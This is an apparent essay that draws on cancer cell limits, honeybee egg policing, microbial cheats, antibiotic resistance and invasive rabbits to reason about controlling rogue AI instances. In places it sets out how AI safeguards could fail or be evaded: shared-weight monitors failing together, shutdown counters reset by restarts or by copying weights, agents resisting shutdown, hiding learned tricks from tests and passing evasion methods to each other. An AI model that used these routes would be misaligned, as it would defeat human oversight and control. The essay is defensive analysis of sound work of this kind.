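Lines of cells seem to break whichever limit they meet first. Lorbeer and colleagues also examined published data on melanomas. Among tumours that had not spread, those with the common BRAF mutation had more often lost both copies of CDKN2A, the gene that encodes p16 (45% against 28%), and less often had mutations that switch on telomerase (78% against 94%). The telomerase difference disappeared in tumours that had spread. Cells with the BRAF mutation apparently have to escape early arrest first and run short of telomeres later. This would also explain why CDKN2A mutations seem to give clones no advantage in normal skin, where the cells have not yet met that arrest.

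Losing CDKN2A is especially damaging because the gene encodes a second protein, ARF, which protects p53 from being broken down. A single deletion can therefore weaken both pathways that human cells must escape. Losing p53 itself weakens three limits at once, because cells rely on it for apoptosis, senescence and their response to worn telomeres.

The division limit has a different weakness. Stem cells must keep dividing throughout life, so the body needs telomerase, which rebuilds telomeres. Every cell has the gene for telomerase, though most keep it switched off. A cancer can therefore switch the gene on instead of evolving a new way to rebuild its telomeres. Almost 90% of cancers do this, and *Cell Immortalization* attributes the rest to another method of lengthening telomeres.

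Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, while people have two, and elephant cells die more readily after DNA damage. This may help explain why such large animals do not get far more cancer, although most of the extra copies are incomplete and biologists are unsure how much they contribute. Spare copies protect against the loss of one copy, but not against a mutation that disables the machinery p53 has to switch on.

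The limits defend against cancer in youth, but they also contribute to disease in old age. Senescent cells release substances that inflame the tissue around them, and in early experiments they made precancerous cells multiply while having little effect on normal ones. Klaver and colleagues describe mice engineered so that researchers could destroy cells containing p16. Removing these cells delayed age-related disease and lengthened the lives of normally ageing mice.

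### Why three safeguards may be little better than one

If the three limits failed independently, together they would be extremely effective. If each fails in 1 line in 100,000, all three fail in 1 line in 10^15, and the expected number of such cases among 10^13 cells is 0.01. But if a single event with a probability of 10^-9 can disable all three at once, the expected number rises to 10,000, a million times higher.

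These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare shared cause can matter more than all the independent failures. Such a cause would be hard to find by testing the limits one at a time, because it would account for only 1 in 10,000 of each limit's failures. The calculation leaves out any growth of the line between failures.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for two safeguards in AI systems. If one fails with probability p and the other with probability q, both fail with probability

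pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. If each fails 1% of the time and they are independent, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 1 in 900. In the example of the cell, the correlation between any two limits is only about 0.0001, far too small for most tests to detect.

Correlations like this occur in ordinary software. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers independently write several versions of a program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would by chance. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety. It compares seven techniques and seven ways they can fail, because layers of protection add nothing if they all fail under the same conditions.

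AI instances that share weights are an extreme case, because one error in judgement can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a company runs a million instances of one model. It trains the model to refuse forbidden actions, uses other copies to review what each instance does, and instructs every instance to shut down if it exceeds its permissions. All three safeguards depend on the same model's judgement. A document that leads one instance to misclassify a forbidden action as allowed may also mislead the reviewer, and an instance that has made that error has no reason to shut down.

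AI instances could also all fail at once, whereas 10,000 cases in the body would be separate events in separate cells. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some widely read text turns all million instances rogue. The expected number of rogue instances is 1,000 a year, but nearly every year would have none and a bad year would have a million. Ten years without an incident would be weak evidence of safety, because there would be a 99% chance of that even with this risk.

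Using models from different developers should help, though how much would need to be tested. Checks that work without a language model are probably more independent. For example, a fixed cap on the number of running instances works the same way whatever the instances have read, as long as they cannot change the cap.

### Death by default for software

Software does not wear out, so a program that copies itself can continue indefinitely unless someone adds a limit. Computer scientists have worked on such limits since 2002 under the name apoptotic computing. In the weak version, operators send a program a signal to shut down. In the strong version, called death by default, the program shuts down unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue.

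The strong version, death by default, is safer when messages can get lost or a program might learn to ignore them. It also shuts down programs that are no longer needed. In one incident, a network's operators retired a computer and gave its name to a new machine a few years later. The new machine then received mail up to three years old that had been waiting on other machines. A forgotten program with valid credentials could reappear in the same way and, for example, install an obsolete update. But under death by default, an attacker can shut down healthy programs by blocking the signals that keep them running.

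A larger problem is that a rogue AI might not carry out the shutdown. Unlike a cell, an AI agent might have a stake in whether it dies. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses an idealised agent that maximises reward and treats death as a state in which it receives zero reward forever. The agent avoids death if its other rewards are positive and seeks death if they are negative. Real AI systems are not ideal maximisers, but the result shows that willingness to shut down can depend on a design choice that seems unrelated to shutdown.

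Expiring permissions don't rely on the program's cooperation. A server gives an instance a credential that lasts, say, an hour, and other machines reject the credential after that. The instance can keep running, but it loses access to files, accounts and tools. This works only on machines that check the credential, so an AI that had copied its weights to a computer it controlled could run there without anyone's permission. To prevent that, operators have to keep the weights where no instance can read them and let a separate system decide how many instances to start.

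Banu also proposes a counterpart to telomeres, a budget that each operation uses up. If every step uses at least 1,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) and the budget is a million, the agent can take at most 1,000 steps. The proof requires that nothing refills the budget, yet Banu also suggests a counterpart to telomerase that resets it for trusted agents. Some long tasks would need a reset, but if cancer is a guide, a rogue system would benefit most from controlling it.

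Where the counter is kept also matters. *Quine* (2026) describes an agent design that gets round the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. As an agent approaches the limit, it can restart as a fresh instance and keep its open files, saved settings and identity as a process on the computer. Each restart would erase a counter kept in the conversation but not one attached to the process. Hayflick's cells kept their count while frozen because it was part of the chromosomes they needed to live. An AI's weights contain no such record, so a copy launched elsewhere would start counting from zero.

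Copying creates another loophole if every new instance gets a full budget, because the limit then applies to each instance separately but not to an instance and all its descendants together. Capping the number of generations helps only if the cap is low, since ten rounds of doubling produce 1,024 instances. A stricter rule would make a parent split its remaining budget among its copies, so that all the instances together could never do more work than the first could have done alone.

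### When every line dies out but the total grows

The number of rogue instances can grow even if limits eventually end every rogue line. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows this with a source–sink model from ecology, in which one population keeps supplying members to another that would otherwise die out. Carrel's culture worked this way, because new cells kept replacing those that reached their limit.

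In Cadotte's model, an authorised population of AI agents starts at H₀ and multiplies by a in each generation. Each authorised agent also produces an average of c unauthorised ones, and each unauthorised agent produces b more, which is the reproduction number R. If there are no unauthorised agents at the start, the expected number after t generations is

H₀c(aᵗ − bᵗ)/(a − b).

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 authorised agents and their number grows by 10% a generation. The leak is 0.1% (c = 0.001), and R is 0.5, so any unauthorised line soon dies out. After 50 generations there are still about 196 unauthorised agents, alongside about 117,000 authorised ones. About 107 of the unauthorised agents have just leaked, and the other 89 come from earlier leaks.

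Even if defenders found the unauthorised agents and stopped all of them from reproducing, so that R fell to zero, there would still be 107 at generation 50. Halving the leak instead, with R still at 0.5, would do slightly better, leaving 98.

The number of unauthorised agents grows because the calculation assumes that the leakage rate stays at 0.1% while the authorised population expands. If the authorised population stayed at 1,000, there would be only about two unauthorised agents at any time. To keep the number that low while growing by 10% a generation, the company would have to cut the leakage rate by about 9% every generation.

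## Honeybees: workers that police each other, and a clone that got past them

Ordinary workers in a honeybee colony police each other by eating eggs that other workers have laid. Although the colony has no specialised defenders, like T cells, to catch members that defect, this policing works so well that only about one male in a thousand has a worker for a mother. But in South Africa the descendants of a single worker have evaded it, and they have been killing colonies since about 1990.

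### Why workers eat each other's eggs

A colony has one queen, roughly 10,000 to 60,000 workers and, in season, several hundred males. The workers are the queen's daughters. They cannot mate, but they have ovaries, and an unfertilised bee egg normally develops into a male. A worker can therefore have sons without mating, but the colony then has to feed them and loses some of her labour.

The biologist Starr suggested in 1984 that workers might gain by stopping one another from reproducing, and Francis Ratnieks worked out the theory in 1988 (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008, *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*). The theory depends on relatedness, the chance that a relative carries a copy of a gene picked at random from the worker. Her own son inherits half her genes, so his relatedness to her is 1/2. The queen's sons are her brothers, and their relatedness to her is only 1/4, because half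 of her genes came from the queen and a brother has a 1/2 chance of inheriting any one of those.

Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. A male bee has only one set of genes and passes all of it to each daughter. Two workers with the same father therefore share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from the queen, which makes their relatedness 3/4. Workers with different fathers share genes only through the queen, which makes it 1/4. If n males each fathered an equal share of the workers, two random workers have the same father with probability 1/n, so their average relatedness is

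(1/n)(3/4) + (1 − 1/n)(1/4) = 1/4 + 1/(2n).

A worker's son inherits half her genes, so his average relatedness to another worker is half of hers, or 1/8 + 1/(4n), where n is the number of males the queen mated with. When n is greater than 2, this is less than a worker's relatedness to her brother, which is 1/4.

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. If a queen mates with 10, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons but only 0.15 to other workers' sons, so natural selection favours workers that eat other workers' eggs and leave the queen's. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to either group, so selection also favours laying her own eggs, and the same worker can both police others and defect.

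Worker policing works well even in large colonies. Ratnieks points out in *Male Production* that a queen can police a small nest alone, as in bumblebees, but could not watch 50,000 workers. When workers police each other, the number of defenders grows with the number of potential defectors. AI instances that check each other's work would have the same advantage, as long as the checkers did not share the defector's fault.

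### What happens to the eggs

In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers destroy each other's eggs. They used forceps to move queen-laid eggs from normal colonies and worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies into neighbouring cells of a comb. They then put the comb into another colony, behind a barrier that kept its queen away, and counted the eggs that remained. Many worker-laid eggs were gone within an hour. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained (0.7%), compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%).

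More than half of the queen's eggs had also disappeared, so this test alone does not show how accurately workers tell the two kinds apart in normal conditions. In other observations over three days, 80% of queen-laid eggs survived but only 2% of worker-laid ones. Nearly all the worker-laid eggs disappeared in both cases, while losses of queen-laid eggs varied a lot.

Counts of adult males agree with this. Visscher bred colonies in which all the queen's sons had pale bodies and half the workers' sons had normal colouring, so he could spot workers' sons by eye among thousands of males. Workers had laid an estimated 7.3% of the male eggs, but only about 0.13% of adult males were workers' sons.

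Some biologists proposed that workers were only clearing out dead eggs, and that worker-laid eggs die more often. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this because workers leave dead eggs alone if the queen laid them, and because colonies without a queen can raise large numbers of workers' sons.

Biologists still disagree about how much relatedness explains worker policing. In 2004 Hammond and Keller argued in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* that researchers had neglected a simpler explanation, that a colony works better when its workers do not spend their time reproducing. Workers also police each other in some species whose queens mate only once, even though these workers are more closely related to their nephews than to their brothers. But relatedness does seem to matter. Ratnieks reports a comparison of 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Among those with behavioural data,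 workers policed each other in all seven species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of 34 others.

The two explanations suggest different ways to motivate AI defenders. If policing benefits defenders only when they have a stake in who reproduces, designers would have to create such a stake. But defenders that care about the group's success may be enough if policing benefits them whenever defection harms the group.

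### Does policing deter workers from laying?

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. In species where workers or queens destroyed a larger share of worker-laid eggs, fewer workers had active ovaries. This policing was about 98% effective in honeybees, where 0.07% of workers had active ovaries, and 41% effective in the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, where 32% did.

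Theory also predicts how many workers would lay if nobody policed. Each additional layer leaves the colony with one worker fewer and has to compete with more eggs for a place, so at some point laying stops being worthwhile. The balance falls where the proportion of workers that lay is

(1 − r)/(1 + r),

where r is the average relatedness among workers. For honeybees r is about 0.3, which gives 54%. In colonies that have lost their queen, policing breaks down and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. About 36% of the workers then have active ovaries, which is below the prediction but some 500 times the normal proportion.

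Ten species is a small sample, and the species differ in more than policing. Workers were also less likely to reproduce in species where queens were much larger than workers. This correlation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but with so few species, that does little to rule out a real effect. The comparison with queenless colonies helps isolate the effect of policing, although losing a queen changes other things too.

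The deterrence comes from natural selection over many generations. Workers eat the eggs but often leave the bee that laid them alone, so she need not learn anything from the loss. Similarly, deleting rogue AI instances would not by itself make the remaining ones behave better. Developers would also have to use what they found to change how they train or instruct the next ones.

### Workers that clone themselves

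The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, comes from the far south of South Africa. Over 99% of the eggs its workers lay develop into females, compared with under 1% in most other honeybees, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. Two nuclei inside the unfertilised egg fuse, which gives it the two sets of chromosomes a female needs. Both sets come from the mother, so the daughter is almost her clone.

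Cloning removes the relatedness benefit of policing. If the queen mated with n males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's clone is 1/4 + 1/(2n), the same as to that other worker and to the queen's daughters. She therefore gains no relatedness by replacing a clone with a queen's daughter, whatever the value of n. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, tested three Cape colonies and found one that did not police at all. One of the studies collected by Neumann (2004), in *Inter- and intraspecific parasitism in honeybees (Apis mellifera L.)*, found that other Cape colonies do police, which gives some support to Hammond and Keller's view. Competition between colonies also limits cloning in the Cape, because colonies with many dominant egg-layers raise less brood.

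The danger is much greater when a Cape worker enters a colony of the neighbouring subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*. Neumann and Moritz (2002), in *The Cape honeybee phenomenon*, describe how she can take over. She activates her ovaries even though the colony has a queen, and gives off chemical signals like a queen's, which suppress egg-laying by other workers. Host workers attack intruders whose signals are still developing, but back away from those with fully developed signals.

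Host workers also remove few of her eggs, possibly because the eggs carry an imitation of the queen's chemical mark, though by 2004 nobody had identified such an imitation. She also tends to lay at the edges of the nest, where workers police less. The host workers feed her larvae better than their own. Her daughters do little work, the colony loses its queen (biologists do not know exactly how), and the host workers gradually die without being replaced. When the colony collapses, the surviving parasites can move to another colony.

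Cape workers in this role can lay enough eggs to strain even normal policing. Neumann reports that they can lay up to 200 eggs a day for three to five months, while laying workers of European subspecies produce up to 15 a day for up to ten days. If policing let through 1.5% of eggs, the European worker's 150 eggs would yield about two sons, neither of which could lay eggs. A Cape worker who laid 200 a day for 100 days would have 300 surviving daughters. If more than one of them did the same, the reproduction number R would be above 1 and the line could grow.

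### One worker's line and the beekeepers who moved it

Beekeepers had reported Cape bees taking over other colonies since 1912. The large outbreak began only after beekeepers moved Cape colonies north in 1990 (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002, *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*). The two subspecies already met in a zone where they interbreed, but trucks carried Cape bees far beyond it. Beekeepers then helped the parasites spread by keeping hives close together, splitting colonies and swapping combs. Neumann considers beekeeping practice the main cause of the outbreak.

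Every parasitic worker in the range of *A. m. scutellata* carries the genetic signature of one ancestral worker, according to the 2019 study *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*. By then, her descendants had spread over about 275,000 square kilometres, an area larger than the United Kingdom.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. An early estimate was more than 30,000 affected colonies. The 2019 study refers to thousands of colonies lost each year, while a research group at Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg estimates 100,000 a year. Some commercial beekeepers lost all their colonies, according to *Infestation of A.m. scutellata swarms by Cape honeybee workers* (2006).

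The genetic change behind the cloning may be very small. In 2019 Aumer and colleagues attributed the cloning to a single DNA variant, although the 2021 paper *Attack of the dark clones* discusses doubts about that explanation. Even if one variant is enough for cloning, a successful parasite also needs queen-like signals, rapid ovary development and a way into other colonies, all of which Cape workers already had.

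Host workers stood to gain more by eating a parasite's eggs than a fellow worker's, because the parasite's offspring are essentially unrelated to them. But the policing that protected them from their own defectors failed against the parasites, whose eggs they could not reliably recognise. Beekeepers also kept bringing the parasites new hosts, so a colony that stopped one intruder could still receive another with the next comb.

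An AI system that relies on its instances to detect defectors among themselves could fail in the same way, because a rogue copy of a model can look and write exactly like an authorised one. Cryptographic credentials are harder to imitate than a scent, though a rogue instance could steal them. Operators might also unknowingly do what the beekeepers did. If they routinely copy stored notes or saved states from one group of instances to another, they could carry the fault past defences that would have contained it.

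### What holds the clone back

The clone has not destroyed the *A. m. scutellata* population, although in 2020 *Genetic diversity and population structure of two subspecies of western honey bees* still described Cape bees as a significant problem in northern South Africa. The parasites are limited partly because they kill the colonies they live in. They produce no males and raise no queens in infested colonies, so they cannot found normal colonies and must keep finding new hosts.

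In a comparison with parasitic workers from the Cape, the clone did more damage within a host colony but spread less readily between colonies. Competition inside hives would favour this combination if beekeepers were doing much of the spreading.

Host colonies have some resistance too. The 2019 study found that they responded more strongly to repeated infection by parasites. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* reports that queens can also suppress the queen-like signals of parasitic workers. Colonies with a queen seem to resist better than those without.

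Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these limits contributes. Moving fewer hives and swapping fewer combs should slow the clone but may not eliminate it, because infested colonies often abandon their nests and join other colonies, taking the parasites with them. Neumann found no counts of how often this happens.

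## Microbes: when cheats spread and when groups hold them down

Biologists can start dozens of microbe populations, add cheats to each and count the survivors within days, so they can see how often the same outcome recurs. Nobody can rerun the spread of the Cape bees in this way. In the microbe experiments, cheats have wiped out whole populations, become a permanent majority and, in one case, evolved back into cooperators.

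### Why a cheat outgrows its neighbours

Many microbes feed by releasing substances called public goods, which help every cell nearby. Baker's yeast, for example, can live on table sugar by making invertase, an enzyme that splits the sugar into simpler ones. The enzyme works at the edge of the cell, so the producer captures only about 1% of the simpler sugars and the rest drifts away to other cells, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*. Making invertase takes energy. A cheat is a cell that consumes the simpler sugars without making the enzyme.

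Suppose a fraction x of a group's cells are cooperators. The public good they make adds bx to every cell's growth, and making it reduces each cooperator's growth by c. In each round, cheats multiply by 1 + bx and cooperators by 1 + bx − c. Cheats' growth is higher by c whatever the value of x, so their share of the group keeps rising. The group's average growth is 1 + (b − c)x, so if b is greater than c, the whole group grows more slowly as cooperators become rarer.

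Cooperators can escape this by keeping enough of the good for themselves. If each keeps an extra amount k, they outgrow cheats whenever k is greater than c. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports this effect in yeast.

### Yeast populations that look healthy

Keeping even 1% of the sugar they make can be enough to save cooperators when they are scarce. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, mixed normal yeast with cheats that lacked the invertase gene, and diluted each culture 667-fold every day so that it had to regrow. The cheats grew faster when cooperators were common, because there was plenty of simple sugar. When cooperators were rare, a cell had little to eat except the sugar it made and kept, so the cooperators grew faster.

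The team followed 60 cultures with different starting densities and proportions of cooperators for five days, or about 50 generations. Cultures that started with too few cooperators for their density died out, even as the cooperators' share was rising. The others moved towards a stable mixture in which 8.6% of cells were cooperators. These mixtures had about 57,800 cells per microlitre, almost as many as the 59,600 in populations without cheats.

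The damage showed only when the team disturbed the cultures. After one day of 32,000-fold dilution, all six pure populations recovered and all six mixed ones died. In tests with shocks of different sizes, the mixed populations were about one-fifth as resilient. The speed of change mattered too. A sudden, lasting increase from 667-fold to 1,739-fold dilution killed five of six mixed populations and none of the pure ones. All the mixed populations survived when the team first raised the dilution to 1,333-fold and waited ten days before the final increase.

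A group of AI agents could similarly keep up its output after most of them had stopped doing a shared task, such as checking each other's work. Measuring output would miss this, so operators would learn more by introducing a burst of errors and seeing whether the group still caught them.

### Cheats that destroy their own population

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperates to survive starvation. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority become hardy spores and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024) describes mutants that make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. These cheats need signals from the cooperators, so they cannot survive without the cells they displace.

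In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put mixtures of cheats and normal cells through repeated cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted alongside the normal cells, while others drove the population to extinction and died with it.

In related work from 2006, most of the mixed populations also died out, according to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*. In one population, however, a single mutation turned a cheat into a cooperator. The new strain, which the researchers named Phoenix, produced more survivors than either the cheat or the original cooperator. In *Comprehensive mutation identification*, Velicer, Raddatz and colleagues (2006) searched its genome for every mutation the line had accumulated on the way from cooperator to cheat and back. One recovery among many extinctions shows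 that a line of cheats can return to cooperating, but it gives no reason to expect this in any particular case.

A cheat's success also depends on its circumstances. Schaal and colleagues found that the advantage of cheating generally shrank or disappeared if the bacteria had been well fed beforehand. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that cooperators from a separately evolved line can resist a cheat that exploits its own parent strain.

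### How separate groups can rescue cooperation

Cooperators can become more common overall even if their share falls within every group. Suppose there are two groups of 100 cells, and group A has far more cooperators than group B.

| | Cooperators | Cheats | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Group A, after | 360 | 50 | 88% |
| Group B, before | 10 | 90 | 10% |
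| Group B, after | 10 | 108 | 8% |
| Both groups, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, after | 370 | 158 | 70% |

In group A the cheats multiply by 5 and the cooperators by 4. In group B the cheats multiply by 1.2 and the cooperators only replace themselves. But most cooperators live in group A, where both types multiply faster, and most cheats live in group B. The average cooperator starts in a group that is 82% cooperators (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the average cheat in one that is 18% cooperators.

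This works only if the groups differ in composition. If both had started with 50 cooperators and 50 cheats, the cheats would have gained in each group and therefore overall. The benefit is also temporary. If each cheat in group A keeps producing 5 offspring for every 4 a cooperator produces, cheats will outnumber cooperators after ten rounds. For cooperation to last, the population has to keep forming new groups that differ from one another.

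The most thorough way to do this is to start each group from a single cell. Every group then begins with only cooperators or only cheats, so the cheats have nobody to exploit. Animal bodies start from one fertilised egg. In 2011 Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues concluded that high relatedness within groups also keeps cheats out in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*. Mutation still supplies new cheats. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) estimates that a mound of *Myxococcus* would contain at least dozens of mutants even if all its cells came from one ancestor, although most of them would soon disappear.

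A population crash caused by cheats can sometimes help cooperation recover. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that shared a compound they needed to survive a lethal stress. A crash could help when the population was spatially divided, probably because it left only a few cells to start each new group, so some groups happened to contain mostly cooperators.

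Individuals can also sort themselves by leaving bad partners. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes a computer model in which cooperators that moved away after a partner defected did better than every other strategy tested. Defectors did better only when new partners were easy to find. This is a worry for AI because an agent on a network can contact thousands of others with almost no effort.

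A more serious difficulty for AI is that competition between groups holds cheats down only if cooperative groups grow faster. Yeast cells that share sugar help other yeast grow, but an AI agent that gives its output to people does not help other agents multiply. Chassang (2026) points out in *Interactive Alignment* that this makes cooperation harder to sustain than in human societies, where groups that cooperate can outcompete those that don't. If AI groups could expand by keeping what they produced, the ones that served people best would grow most slowly, and competition would favour the ones that served people least. Operators could reverse this by giving more computing power to groups that behave well, as long as they still control the computers and can tell which groups behave well.

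### Do bacteria poison their cheats?

When cells mix freely, cooperators might still survive by punishing cheats, as honeybee workers do when they eat each other's eggs. The best-known proposed example is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect people. Its cells release protein-digesting enzymes once chemical signals show that enough other cells are nearby. Cheats have a broken receptor for one of these signals, so they don't make the enzymes but still absorb the digested food.

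Wang, Schaefer and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters* that cooperators poison these cheats with cyanide. The signals that switch on the enzymes also switch on cyanide production and, in their account, resistance to it. A mutation that stopped a cell from contributing would therefore also remove its protection.

Two teams tested this in 2019 and reached opposite conclusions. In *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019) mixed one cheat with every 99 cooperators. Some of the cooperators could make cyanide and some could not, and after a day the cheats had done equally well against both. Adding cyanide slowed cheats and cooperators by the same amount, apparently because cyanide itself switches on the resistance genes. The team also detected no cyanide in the well-aerated conditions used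 in the 2015 study.

Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations*, found that about 60 micromoles of cyanide per litre killed half the cheats, while killing half the cooperators took about 470. Two members of this team had also worked on the 2015 study. In their cultures, cheats that started at 1% of the population levelled off at around 20%. When the team removed a resistance gene from the cooperators, the cheats reached about half the population within three days, and after the fifth day there were too few cooperators to keep the culture going. This last result is weak evidence of policing, because cooperators poisoned by their own cyanide would become a smaller share of the population even if cyanide did not harm cheats.

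Smith and colleagues favour another explanation for why cheats level off. Cooperators far outnumber cheats at the start, so the next helpful mutation is more likely to occur in a cooperator. A large majority can so have an advantage without policing anyone, if its members can improve and pass the improvement on.

The growth medium may account for some of the disagreement. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters*, found that populations were stable in a medium containing ammonium sulfate, but that without it cheats took over and the populations collapsed. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes evidence of policing in *Myxococcus* too, where cooperators evolved a way to suppress cheats after prolonged exploitation, although nobody knows how they do it.

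Engineers could use the proposed mechanism whether or not *Pseudomonas* does. For example, they could make an AI instance's tools work only through a channel that records what it does, so an instance that avoided being recorded would lose the tools. But if Smith and colleagues are right about cyanide, the bacteria show how this could fail, because their cheats had another way to switch on the protection.

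### Resistance that spreads sideways

Bacteria can pick up genes from their neighbours as well as inherit them. Plasmids, small rings of DNA that pass between cells and sometimes between species, carry much of the antibiotic resistance that worries doctors. Chassang compares them to the text, code and files that AI agents exchange, which can carry a useful trick or a persuasive idea between agents built on different models. He thinks this kind of transfer fits the Hugging Face attack better than self-copying does, because the published reports describe agents sharing ideas and do not suggest that they made full copies of themselves.

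When defection spreads this way, the reproduction number R is how many agents each defector recruits. Capping the number of running instances would not reduce R, because the recruits are already running. To reduce it, operators would have to limit or inspect what agents send one another.

Chassang also draws a lesson from antibiotics about weak defences. A drug can favour resistant bacteria even at doses too low to stop ordinary ones from growing, though doctors once assumed otherwise. In *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011) grew resistant and ordinary strains together and found that resistance spread at between 1/4 and 1/230 of the dose that stops ordinary bacteria from growing, depending on the drug and the mutation. A weak dose leaves ordinary bacteria alive but slows their growth. At 1/30 of the inhibitory dose of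 tetracycline, for example, ordinary bacteria grew about 15% more slowly, while the resistant strain seemed unaffected.

Resistant mutants had the same advantage whether they started at 1 in 10,000 or at half the population. If that advantage were 10% per generation, mutants starting at 1 in 10,000 would reach half the population in about 100 generations, or roughly two days for bacteria that divide every half-hour. The team also grew 20 initially nonresistant lines of *Salmonella* at a quarter of the inhibitory dose of streptomycin. After 400 generations, all 20 contained cells that could grow at more than eight times the dose that had stopped their ancestors.

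Low doses also favour resistance mutations that slow growth only a little. At a high dose, even a mutation that badly slows growth can spread, because the drug kills its competitors. At a low dose, a mutation spreads only if it slows growth less than the drug slows the growth of non-resistant microbes. Such resistance is less likely to disappear when the drug is withdrawn.

Chassang argues that if AI agents repeatedly meet weak safeguards and aren't contained, they can learn to get round them and pass on what they learn. Laboratories that test agents under poor security would then endanger everyone else. This is plausible, but Gullberg's experiments show selection over hundreds of generations, whereas an agent might discover a way past a safeguard in a single run. The discovery lasts only if something preserves it, such as a shared file or further training. Operators who find the file can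 delete it, which is much easier than removing a plasmid from the world's bacteria. The analogy is closest when developers train on successful runs, because training then favours whatever got past the safeguard.

The antibiotic results also don't show how weak a safeguard has to be before it does harm. *Evolution of antibiotic resistance at low antibiotic concentrations* (Stanton, Murray and colleagues, 2020) found that ciprofloxacin favoured resistance at about the concentrations already present in the environment, but that macrolide antibiotics did so only at concentrations ten to a hundred times higher than those measured there. If the threshold varies this much between drugs, it probably varies between AI safeguards too.

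Chassang suggests that developers keep their most capable monitoring models out of general use, as doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve, so that other agents have no chance to adapt to them. But when a defence has rarely faced attackers, its developers have also had little chance to find its faults.

Chassang acknowledges that the analogy is limited because bacteria, like tumours, cannot plan ahead. A laboratory can detect drug-resistant bacteria by exposing them to the drug, but an AI agent that recognised a test could hide what it had learned.

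## Invasive species: small introductions that changed whole ecosystems

An invasive species comes from outside the ecosystem it invades, whereas tumours and microbial cheats descend from cells that cooperated. It may therefore be a closer match for a rogue AI that has left its developer's computers and reached other people's. Ecologists divide an invasion into stages. People carry a species to a new region, on purpose or by accident (transport), and some of its members escape or are released (introduction). The survivors breed until their population is unlikely to die out by chance (establishment), extend their range (spread) and damage other species or people's livelihoods (harm).

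Most introductions fail because a newcomer has to get through every stage. Some animals die on the journey, and others arrive in the wrong climate. If only a few survive, they may not find mates, or one drought may kill them all. The formula for a line's survival, 1 − 1/R, assumes that a founder can reproduce alone, so it overestimates the chance of survival for most animals.

### Ninety shipments of rabbits, then one more

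Rabbits were established in parts of Australia decades before they overran it. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that five domestic rabbits came to Sydney with the British fleet of 1788, and that settlers imported rabbits to the mainland more than 90 times before 1859. At least 30% of these importations ended in releases into the wild. The rabbits were often tame, with floppy ears or fancy coats, and nearly all of them died out or stayed near where they started.

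In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, asked his family in England for rabbits to hunt. A relative later recalled that the family could get only six wild ones, so they added seven from villagers' hutches. The 13 rabbits probably bred on the 80-day voyage, because 24 landed on Christmas Day. Within three years Austin had thousands, so their numbers must have doubled about every six months or faster. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate recorded for an introduced mammal, and reached Australia's west coast by 1906.

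Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of 62 mainland rabbits with that of rabbits from Britain, France and domestic breeds. Fifty-seven of the 62, some from sites thousands of kilometres apart, belonged to one group with mixed wild and domestic ancestry. The British rabbits most like them lived in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught theirs. Using DNA that passes only from mother to offspring, the team traced the mainland rabbits back to about five imported females. The other five rabbits, all from in or near Sydney, came from separate introductions that had stayed local.

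Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits succeeded because their wild ancestry suited them to life outdoors. Sheep farmers also helped by creating pasture and killing predators, but if that had been enough, several of the local populations should have expanded. Rabbits in Tasmania and New Zealand followed the same pattern, staying local for decades and then multiplying in the 1860s after wild stock arrived. The New Zealand case is less clear-cut, because *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* attributes the domestic rabbits' failure to spread to a lack of grassy farmland. The invasions probably needed both pasture and wild ancestry.

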